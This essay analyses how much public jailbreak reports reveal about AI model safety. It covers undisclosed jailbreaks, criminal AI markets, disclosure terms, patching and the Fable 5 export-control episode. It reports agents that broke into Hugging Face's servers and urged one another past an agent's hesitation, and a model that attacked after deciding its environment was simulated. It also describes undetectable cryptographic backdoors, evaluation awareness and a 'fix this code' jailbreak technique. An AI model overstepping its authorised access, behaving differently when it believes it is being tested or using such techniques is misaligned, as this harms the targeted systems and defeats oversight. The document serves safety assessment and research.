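One was the number of agents and how long they had to learn from each other. The earliest unauthorised message in OpenAI's timeline dates from May 12, and the agents got into Hugging Face's servers two months later. Hundreds of them took part in the intrusion. They were supposed to work separately, but they divided up the tasks and shared their discoveries, so an agent could start from what others had achieved.

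The agents also adopted goals from each other. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A tester who questioned only the first agent might have concluded that it would not run such code.

The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that spent unusually high effort on a task also did most of the harm. Many already had the answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. An ordinary user can set an impossible task but will rarely pay for hundreds of agents to keep trying.

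Outsiders can separately test some of the factors that can contribute to a serious incident. A short coding task can show whether a model cheats when it gets stuck, and researchers with a modest budget can put ten agents in a simulated office. Such tests may give useful warnings, but they don't show how often these factors will combine to cause a serious incident.

Long tasks are also expensive to test enough times to estimate a failure rate. If 300 month-long jobs all finish without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate per job, which is a very weak limit for an agent that manages a company's payroll. One agent would need 25 years to do the jobs in sequence. Three hundred agents could do them in a month, but most volunteers couldn't afford to run that many.

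Real authority is even harder to reproduce. A volunteer can give an agent a pretend bank account, but won't be given a power station to test it on. Developers have the same difficulty, since a realistic test can do real damage and a safe one may be unrealistic. Anthropic's tests turned out to be realistic only because of a mistake, and the company has since called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the added realism of internet access against the risks.

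Some conditions have not occurred yet, so nobody can sample them. An agent that trades shares today deals mainly with people and fairly simple programs. In a few years, most of the other traders may be agents built on the same model, and they may all react to bad news in the same way at the same moment. Testing today's agent in today's market provides little evidence of whether they would.

### Flaws that no feasible search would find

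The obstacles described so far are practical, and enough money and cooperation would remove most of them. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proves a mathematical limit on what testing could ever show.

A backdoor is a hidden way to make a system misbehave, known only to whoever put it there. For example, a bank might pay another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could build in a backdoor that lets it get any loan approved by making small changes to the application.

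The simplest version of their construction uses a digital signature, which is a code attached to a message to prove who sent it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but a program can check one without the key. The dishonest company starts with an honestly trained model and adds a check that runs before every answer and treats some insignificant digits of the application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the altered model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model.

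The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible. This holds even if the tester also has the honest model and can compare the two models' answers.

Suppose each guess at a signature has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. If a billion people each made a billion guesses, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 3 in 10²¹. In the earlier worked example, an assessor who began with even odds that the backdoor existed would still have even odds afterwards. A deliberate attack would be no better than ordinary use, because neither would find the backdoor.

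No search, however clever, does better unless the cryptography is weak. The discoveries of December 2026 suggest that even widely trusted methods can be weak, although a dishonest developer could use one of the newer post-quantum signatures instead.

Examining the model's internal numbers could reveal a simple signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who fully inspects the finished model and its training data. The proof assumes that a lattice-related problem is hard to solve. Language models are much more complicated, but Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built cryptographic backdoors into the type of network language models use. Defenders could not trigger them even with full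 access to the network.

This isn't evidence that any AI model in use contains such a backdoor. Somebody has to plant it on purpose, and a flaw that arises by accident in training has no secret key to protect it. The result matters most to a buyer who doesn't fully trust the developer, or to a developer who worries about a dishonest employee. Years of failed public attacks shouldn't reassure either of them. They would have to know who trained the model and check how it was done, or perhaps retrain it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a later paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues, shows that for some simple tasks a user can cancel out a backdoor without finding it, but nobody has extended this to a general-purpose language model.

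### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in a test without anyone having planted anything. If it can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave more cautiously than usual. Its test results will then be better than its behaviour in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 83%, and a group of people scored 92%. Both did better on transcripts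 of agents at work than on chats.

The models dated from the first half of 2025, so the best current models may well be better at recognising tests. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not change its behaviour if it does. There is some evidence that behaviour does change. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that the group's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated how models' awareness of evaluation affects what they do.

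A model that recognises tests could seem much safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, recognises 95% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. It will misbehave in about one test in 20,000, so a tester who runs 20,000 tests has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper limit of about one failure in 6,700 tasks, though the true rate in real tasks is more than six times as high. More tests would eventually expose the problem, but only because the model fails to recognise some of them.

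A model can also behave worse when it believes that a situation is only a test. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, but went ahead after convincing itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later re-created this incident in a simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the experiment can't show what they would have done if they had believed the targets were real. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise.

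Public attacks have the same weakness, because a typical jailbreak attempt looks like an attack and a model may well treat it as one. Some flaws appear only when a model thinks nobody is testing it. For those flaws, a million ordinary conversations could be better evidence than a million attacks, because the conversations are real. However, most conversations give a model little opportunity to do serious harm.

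### Assessors inside the companies

Developers can address the lack of access by letting outsiders in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

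Assessors inside a company can examine models that the public will never use, and can do so early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's finding that some of the agents' bad habits had become more common during training supports this argument.

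Besides attacking models, assessors may be able to read records of what the models did. This partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness if the records come from real work. Anthropic found its three incidents by reading old transcripts, and no number of new attacks on its public products would have revealed them.

The arrangements are still small. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, covering training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Six weeks should be enough to find obvious gaps, but OpenAI's staff took longer than that to understand what their agents were doing.

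Critics say the access is also too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

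The July incident makes Von Arx's complaint look serious. Some OpenAI employees had seen the warning signs in May, but the people who needed to know had not heard about them. An assessor might have made the connection if allowed to read internal messages and question anyone, but might easily have missed it if limited to speaking with employees on an approved list.

The public also sees only part of what the assessors learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could disclose that it had redacted its report at Anthropic's request and say whether the redactions affected its findings. Apollo Research has a similar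 right to describe the limits of its work at OpenAI. These rights help readers decide how much weight to give a favourable report, but readers still have to trust the assessors' judgement, whereas anyone can repeat an attack on a public model.

Even an assessor with unlimited access inside OpenAI can't test a market that doesn't exist yet or find a cryptographic backdoor by querying the model. These agreements also don't cover the thousands of companies and public bodies that build AI models into their own systems.

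### What public models reveal about restricted ones

Public attacks can still give indirect evidence about systems that the public can't reach. Developers often build several versions on the same base model, so a weakness in the public version is a good reason to check the others for it. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on one model often worked on models from other companies, and two versions of the same model should usually have even more in common.

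The July incident gives some support to this. OpenAI's internal model led the intrusion, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, repeated one of the break-ins and copied private test data to a public page. Such behavior was evidently not unique to the internal model.

It is much riskier to infer that a restricted system is safe because a related public system has withstood attacks. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but that result did not show how the model would behave in OpenAI's laboratory, where it had fewer safeguards and could learn from other agents.

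Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a restricted model has a certain flaw, and a 60% chance that the public version shares the flaw if the restricted model has it. Suppose also that people search the public version so thoroughly that they would certainly find and report the flaw if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability that the restricted model has the flaw falls from 50% to about 29%. More searching can't lower it further, because there is a 40% chance that the public version lacks the flaw even if the restricted model has it. This 40% plays the same role as *u*, the chance that nobody tries the right kind of input.

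The 60% figure would be a fair guess for a weakness that comes from training data both versions share. For a failure that requires abilities or permissions only the restricted system has, the figure would be close to zero, and the public record would leave the assessor's estimate at almost 50%.

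## What happens to jailbreaks that are found and not reported?

People who break a public model often have good reasons to tell nobody. A criminal wants the method to keep working, and a researcher may fear that publishing it would help someone build a weapon. In the earlier worked example, *d* was the chance that a flaw becomes public once a searcher has found it, and even a value of 0.7 removed much of the evidence of safety from a long search. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, *d* is probably well below 0.7.

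### What criminals buy and sell

Since 2023, criminals have sold chatbots with names like WormGPT, which they advertise as willing to answer anything. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this trade. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised malicious AI services, and these covered 14 different services.

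The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. Five ran on models with too little filtering to require a jailbreak, and three used jailbreaks. The researchers also paid for three others, including WormGPT, but never received access. WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses took in about $28,000 in two months.

Lin and colleagues found 198 free chatbots on two public hosting sites that would produce malware, phishing emails or scam websites. Of the 182 jailbreak prompts they gathered, 127 were publicly visible on the chatbots' own pages. The researchers alerted both sites in autumn 2023, but about three quarters of the chatbots were still available the following March.

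Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, examined the market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro. They found no criminals running a competitive model of their own. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that another security firm, ThreatDown, reached a similar conclusion about a newer service by examining its code. Sellers' claims have often been very different from what investigators found:

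| Service | What the seller offered | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | An unrestricted chatbot for €109 a month | No access after payment |
| WolfGPT (2023) | A tool for malware and phishing, for $150 | An older OpenAI model with little filtering |
| Xanthorox (2025) | An uncensored model on the seller's own computers, for $300 a month | Probably mainstream models, including Google's |
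| KawaiiGPT (2025) | A free tool much like WormGPT | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 |
| Kriminal.ai (2026) | A chatbot with "no filters, no guardrails" | Rented access tied to xAI's Grok |

Such a service shows only that somebody can get forbidden answers out of some model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break, so a seller who relies on either may not need a secret jailbreak of a well-defended model. These investigations give little reason to think that the sellers have one.

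It is hard to tell whether the trade in jailbreaks is growing. The security company Group-IB tracked 251 posts on dark web forums that requested or offered jailbreaks in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. But Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found signs that jailbreaks were becoming scarce. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, found 97,895 threads related to AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Discussion of models made for criminal use had declined since early 2024, as people turned to jailbreaking mainstream ones. Since late 2024, forum users had complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week.

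Both findings could be right. Group-IB counted requests as well as offers, and people may ask for jailbreaks more often when they can't find any.

The forum evidence is mostly about small-time criminals. Hughes and colleagues left out organised crime groups and governments, and they concede that people who use AI effectively may have less reason to post about it. They argue that a breakthrough would still have shown up on the forums, because it would have brought its owner customers and admiration. The argument is convincing about sellers, but less so about a group that wants a jailbreak for its own use.

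Some groups have reason to keep the jailbreaks they find secret. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe an espionage campaign in which hackers with suspected ties to China used Claude against government bodies. The public learned of it because Anthropic published a report, and the hackers were unlikely to disclose it themselves. The armed group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

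### Reports that stay confidential

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave are mainly concerned with people who want to report a jailbreak and can't easily do so. Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite procedure for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of the reports these two accept come with a promise of secrecy.

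| Where an outsider can send a jailbreak | What it covers | What the finder can expect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private bounty | Biological weapons | A possible reward, and no publication without consent |
| Anthropic's private bounty | Biological weapons | A possible reward, and no publication without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's open cyber program | Cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | No reward, but freedom to publish once both sides agree on timing |
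| Google's feedback buttons | Single answers, with no way to explain the method | No acknowledgement |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Any problem with a model's output | No guarantee of a reply |

Meta excludes jailbreaks from its program for reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company formerly called xAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Later versions of Grok resisted the same jailbreak much better, so the company may have acted on the report without saying so.

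The company may have had too few people to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to legal risk as another possible reason. A developer that writes down a danger creates a record that could help someone sue it for negligence, and ignoring an email leaves less of a record than discussing it.

The confidentiality terms of the two bounties are very broad. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without ...". OpenAI's cover "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under coordinated disclosure, the older custom in software security, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for a few months while the company fixes it, and is then free to publish.

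There is a reasonable case for keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because publishing it could help someone get weapons instructions that same day. The case is weaker after the fix. The jailbreak may still work on other companies' models, but then those companies need to hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the agreements let a finder tell them. Several developers have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though the public doesn't see how much they share.

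Developers can also publish the results themselves, as Anthropic did when it reported 21 serious jailbreaks from bounties on four versions of its classifiers. That was useful, but Anthropic decided when to publish and in how much detail. While the bounties were running, an outsider who saw no published jailbreaks from them couldn't have known whether participants had found 21 or none.

The terms also keep some people from taking part. One commenter on the OpenAI bounty wrote that the subject interested them very much, but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Secrecy therefore weakens the evidence from a bounty because it hides what participants find and may raise *u*, the chance that nobody tries the right kind of input.

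Someone who turns down the bounties can still post a jailbreak online, as many do, but this carries a legal risk. Most developers forbid users to search for harmful outputs, and it is often unclear whether their promises not to take legal action against researchers cover jailbreaks. *Research Threats*, an archive kept by the disclosure project disclose.io, lists 75 confirmed legal threats against people who reported or published security flaws in good faith. Most people who publish a jailbreak will never receive a legal threat, but the risk may deter a cautious academic from publishing.

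### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced a technique that supposedly worked on every leading model but did not publish it, citing a fear of more model bans. A month earlier, a jailbreak that Pliny had published helped prompt the US government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, according to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026).

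Other people can't check the claim without the method. Pliny likes an audience, and claiming to have a secret attack that works on every model brings publicity whether or not the claim is true. But Pliny also has a long record of successful jailbreaks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks in the same month, which is weak evidence against the claim because FAR.AI may not have tried anything similar.

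Whether or not this technique worked, the announcement suggests that *d* can fall suddenly. Jailbreakers who publish for fun or fame used to risk little, since the worst likely result was that the developer blocked the method. If publication can take a model away from all its users, including the jailbreaker, more jailbreakers will keep quiet. A drop in published jailbreaks after June 2026 would therefore be weaker evidence of better safeguards than the same drop a year earlier.

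Pliny at least said that the technique existed, but someone with the same worry who cared less about attention would have said nothing.

### How long secret flaws last

The older market in software flaws gives some idea of how long people can keep jailbreaks secret. Governments and criminals collect zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 of them from 2002 to 2016. About 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times. This made the data unusually valuable, because a study of only publicly known flaws can't show how long the others stay hidden.

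The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after someone privately discovered it. Turning a flaw into a working attack took a median of only 22 days, so the attack could be used for most of that time. Threatpost reports that roughly a quarter of the flaws would stay hidden for about 9.5 years.

These figures fit a simple model in which a secret flaw is equally likely to become public in any month, however old it is. With an average life of 6.9 years, the share still secret after *t* years is e^(−*t*/6.9), which is 25% after 9.5 years. A secret flaw then has about a 13.5% chance of becoming public in any one year and a 3.6% chance in any three months. If secret jailbreaks became public at the same rate, and a model was its developer's newest for only three months, 96% of the model's secret jailbreaks would still be secret when its successor arrived.

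Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* (2017) summarises RAND's conclusion that revealing a secret software flaw may protect people only modestly, so keeping it secret can be reasonable. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point about how the US government decides whether to disclose the flaws it holds. If flaws last long enough and other people rarely find them, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one.

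Jailbreaks of hosted models should be harder to keep secret than software flaws, at least from the developer. Someone who knows of a flaw in Windows can test it on a private computer, but every use of a jailbreak on ChatGPT passes through OpenAI's servers. Ciancaglini and Sancho note that a developer who discovers malware using its model can cut off the malware's access at once. This may be why the methods that circulate on crime forums last only days.

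However, those are methods that many people use. A developer is much less likely to notice a spy who sends one forbidden request a month than a thousand forum members who send the same prompt. When people download a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or fix the copies they already have. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had started to share jailbreaks for such models because the models are "frozen in time", even though they are generally less capable.

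Some old jailbreaks still work after a model is replaced. 0DIN, a bug bounty business that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tries its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall reports that 130 of its jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Most of the catalogue seems to stop working against a better-defended model, but somebody who had one of the 11 could have used it on Fable 5 the day the model came out. Fable 5's count may be somewhat low because the model went offline before the tests were complete. 0DIN also sells testing tools, so it has an interest in showing that old jailbreaks still work.

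### Do secrets come out anyway?

A jailbreak that does real damage can become known even if its finder doesn't report it, because users talk, victims complain, or another searcher finds the same thing. But these happen less reliably than one would hope, so a failure to report can still matter.

The jailbreaks that leak when people talk are mostly ones that many people know. Suppose each person who knows a jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it each month. The chance that it becomes public within three months is about 95% if 50 people know it, but about 6% if only one person does. The absence of public leaks is therefore fairly good evidence that no large group is using a jailbreak, but very weak evidence that no individual is.

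Harm is a less dependable signal, because victims rarely know that a model was involved. A person who loses money to a scam email can't tell whether a jailbroken model wrote it. AI-assisted crime tools can also go unnoticed for a long time, even when they contain direct evidence of the model they use. Ciancaglini and Sancho give the example of MalTerminal, a program that uses an OpenAI model to write ransomware. It came to light in September 2025 but relied on a service that OpenAI had stopped supporting in November 2023, so somebody had presumably written it nearly two years earlier.

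Developers may spot misuse long before the public hears of it. In June 2025 Google detected malware that prompted Gemini to help disguise its code, but didn't publish a report until November. Such a delay may be sensible while investigators are still working, but many models are succeeded by newer ones in less time.

The strongest part of the argument is that someone else may find the same flaw. In March 2021 the security researcher Saar Amar found a flaw in Apple's software, which he planned to report in August after preparing a fuller account. Sophos reports that somebody else apparently found it and used it in attacks before then. Amar called the flaw as trivial as they come, which suggests that the flaws that are easiest to find are the hardest to keep secret. Pliny also independently developed a jailbreak that used methods similar to those in the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, and posted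 about it soon afterwards.

Using AI to search for jailbreaks will probably make rediscovery more common, as it seems to have done for software flaws. But a rediscovered jailbreak becomes public only if the new finder publishes it. If ten people find the same universal jailbreak and all ten have signed OpenAI's agreement, their ten reports will go only to OpenAI.

### Why the worst jailbreaks are the quietest

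People have little reason to hide a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear. No developer pays for it, nobody gets hurt, and people enjoy sharing funny screenshots. For jailbreaks like this, *d* is probably close to 1, so if nobody has posted one for months, there may well be none that a hobbyist can easily find.

Nearly every incentive discourages people from publishing a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Someone who finds one can try for $50,000 from OpenAI, whose terms require them to keep quiet. A responsible finder who dislikes the terms may still not want to publish it, and a terrorist won't. Professional testers seldom publish their methods either. Gleave's research found between tens and hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two leading models, built from simple techniques that were already public. Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system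 it tested, said that breaking models looks very easy on Twitter and perhaps very hard in companies' papers.

Suppose that only one finder in ten would let such a jailbreak become public (*d* = 0.1), and that all the finders have the same reasons for silence. An assessor starts with even odds that the jailbreak exists and, as before, puts *u* at 0.2. After a very long search with no published jailbreak, the probability that one exists is still about 48%, compared with 31% when *d* was 0.7.

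The developer could learn much more than the public from the same search. If seven finders in ten would report the jailbreak to the company in confidence, and no report arrives, the company can lower its own estimate to 31% while everyone else stays at 48%. So when a developer says nobody has published a universal jailbreak of its model, it helps to ask whether anybody has reported one privately. The developer's answer would be more useful if someone else had checked it, because developers grade these reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish, and a low grade keeps a jailbreak out of the count.

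## What does patching do to the record of visible failures?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak, whether from a public post or a confidential report, will usually try to block it. If the patch works, people stop reporting that jailbreak. After enough patches there may be few reports, either because the model has hardly any flaws left or because it has many that nobody has reported yet.

### One prompt, one technique or a whole class

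Developers can patch a jailbreak by retraining the model to refuse, which may also change how it answers other requests. They can instead update a safeguard classifier without changing the model. Or they can ban the accounts that used the jailbreak, which stops those users but leaves the flaw open to everyone else.

When Anthropic revised the classifier that guards Claude Fable 5 against biological misuse, it rewrote the classifier's list of rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and produced new training data from the rules. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. Anthropic wanted to block fewer harmless questions, but a developer could follow the same steps to block a new jailbreak.

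A patch may stop one prompt, every prompt that uses the same technique, or a whole class of related techniques. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the published prompt stops working in each case.

Some early patches seem to have been narrow. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts from online communities on three versions of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The prompts worked about equally well on the March and June versions. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts from the major communities succeeded less than 10% of the time. But that version also refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the failed prompts were used to ask, so it had apparently learned to recognise the prompts rather than the harm in the requests. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

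### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and this one was the largest it had used.

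People soon claimed to have broken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one claim, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Schneier (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

The report that mattered most came from researchers at Amazon. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the problems. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter by phone with the White House. Hall thinks that a jailbreak published by Pliny the Liberator also helped prompt what followed, but Anthropic's timeline mentions only Amazon's report.

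The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. It barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the Commerce Department had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

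On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

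Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter for one technique. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show how often other techniques would work, and other techniques did exist. According to Anthropic's report on the model, which CNAS cites, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. On June 30, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

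### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic at first called Amazon's finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

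Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who later wrote about the PHP flaws, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders, who constantly need to ask for repairs. Anthropic did block the technique, but the extra false alarms in coding and debugging are the sort of drawback she predicted.

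On June 26, CNAS considered the jailbreak's severity unresolved and argued that the government needed a standing process for judging such reports. Much of the evidence that the jailbreak was minor came from Anthropic or from a reviewer it had chosen. However, about 100 cybersecurity professionals, including some from Google and Nvidia, also pointed out in an open letter that other models could do the same work. Anthropic was therefore probably right about this technique, though that doesn't establish how well Fable 5 would resist others.

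After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early version with four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
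| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The four scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, Amazon's finding would probably be at or near level 0.

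CNAS proposes four similar criteria. One, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also over long agent tasks. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth.

The scale makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes old reports harder to use as evidence. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. As other tools improve, a developer's count of serious jailbreaks can therefore fall even if its safeguards stay the same.

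### Fifty flaws or five thousand?

Suppose public reports of jailbreaks in a model fall from 20 a month to 2 after the developer patches 40 flaws. The patches removed 80% of the flaws if the model started with 50, but only 0.8% if it started with 5,000.

It may seem that such a large fall rules out 5,000 flaws. It would if every flaw were equally easy to find and people kept searching as hard as before, since removing 40 flaws out of 5,000 would reduce the reports only from 20 a month to about 19.8. But some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose that people report each of 40 easy flaws 0.45 times a month on average. The remaining reports could come from ten harder flaws, with 0.2 reports a month each, or from 4,960 very hard ones, each of which would turn up about once in 200 years. Both possibilities fit the record:

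| | 50 flaws at first | 5,000 flaws at first |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a month before the patches | 20 | 20 |
| Reports a month after 40 patches | 2 | 2 |
| Flaws left | 10 | 4,960 |
| New flaws expected in the next three months | 4.5 | 6 |
| New flaws expected in the next two years | 10 | 48 |

Two more years of searching and patching would show which was right, but three months would not, because chance could easily turn an expected 4.5 reports into 6. Leading models are often replaced before two years have passed.

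In both cases, a searcher or criminal with the public's skills and methods would take ten times as long to find a flaw after the patches. The number of remaining flaws becomes important when someone has a better method. A new AI tool that found each remaining flaw 100 times as fast would turn up about 195 in its first month if 4,960 were left, but no more than ten if ten were left. The jump in Firefox's security fixes when AI searchers arrived looks more like the first result.

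Publicity can make a patch look more effective than it was. If 15 of a month's 20 reports describe versions of one famous jailbreak, blocking it removes three quarters of the reports but fixes only one flaw. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which jailbreaks people were using in 2023, and found that the dominant prompts changed over time.

### Other reasons for fewer reports

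The number of public reports depends on how many hours people search, how many jailbreaks they find per hour, and what share they publish. Suppose half the searchers move to newer models, and finders publish 40% of their jailbreaks instead of 80% because more have joined confidential bounties. If finds per hour also drop by 60%, public reports fall by 90%. Someone who attributed the whole fall to better safeguards would think that finding a jailbreak took ten times as long as before, when it took only two and a half times as long.

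Even a real rise in the time it takes to find a flaw doesn't prove that few flaws are left. A developer that quickly bans suspicious accounts slows every attempt without removing any flaws. The bans may discourage a hobbyist, but a well-funded group can open more accounts.

Several observations would help to show why reports had fallen:

| Explanation | Time-to-break for new attackers | Patched techniques in new wording | Confidential reports |
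|---|---|---|---|
| Patches blocked whole classes | Rises | Mostly fail | Fall |
| Patches blocked only known prompts | Changes little | Often work | Continue |
| Searchers moved elsewhere | Changes little | Work as often as before | Fall |
| Finders kept quiet in public | Changes little | Work as often as before | Hold steady or rise |

The attackers should be new to the model and paid for a fixed number of hours, so that the figures include people who fail. If they took much longer than an equally skilled group did before the patches, that would be good evidence that the model had become harder to break. The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 are evidence against such an improvement, since every round produced universal jailbreaks.

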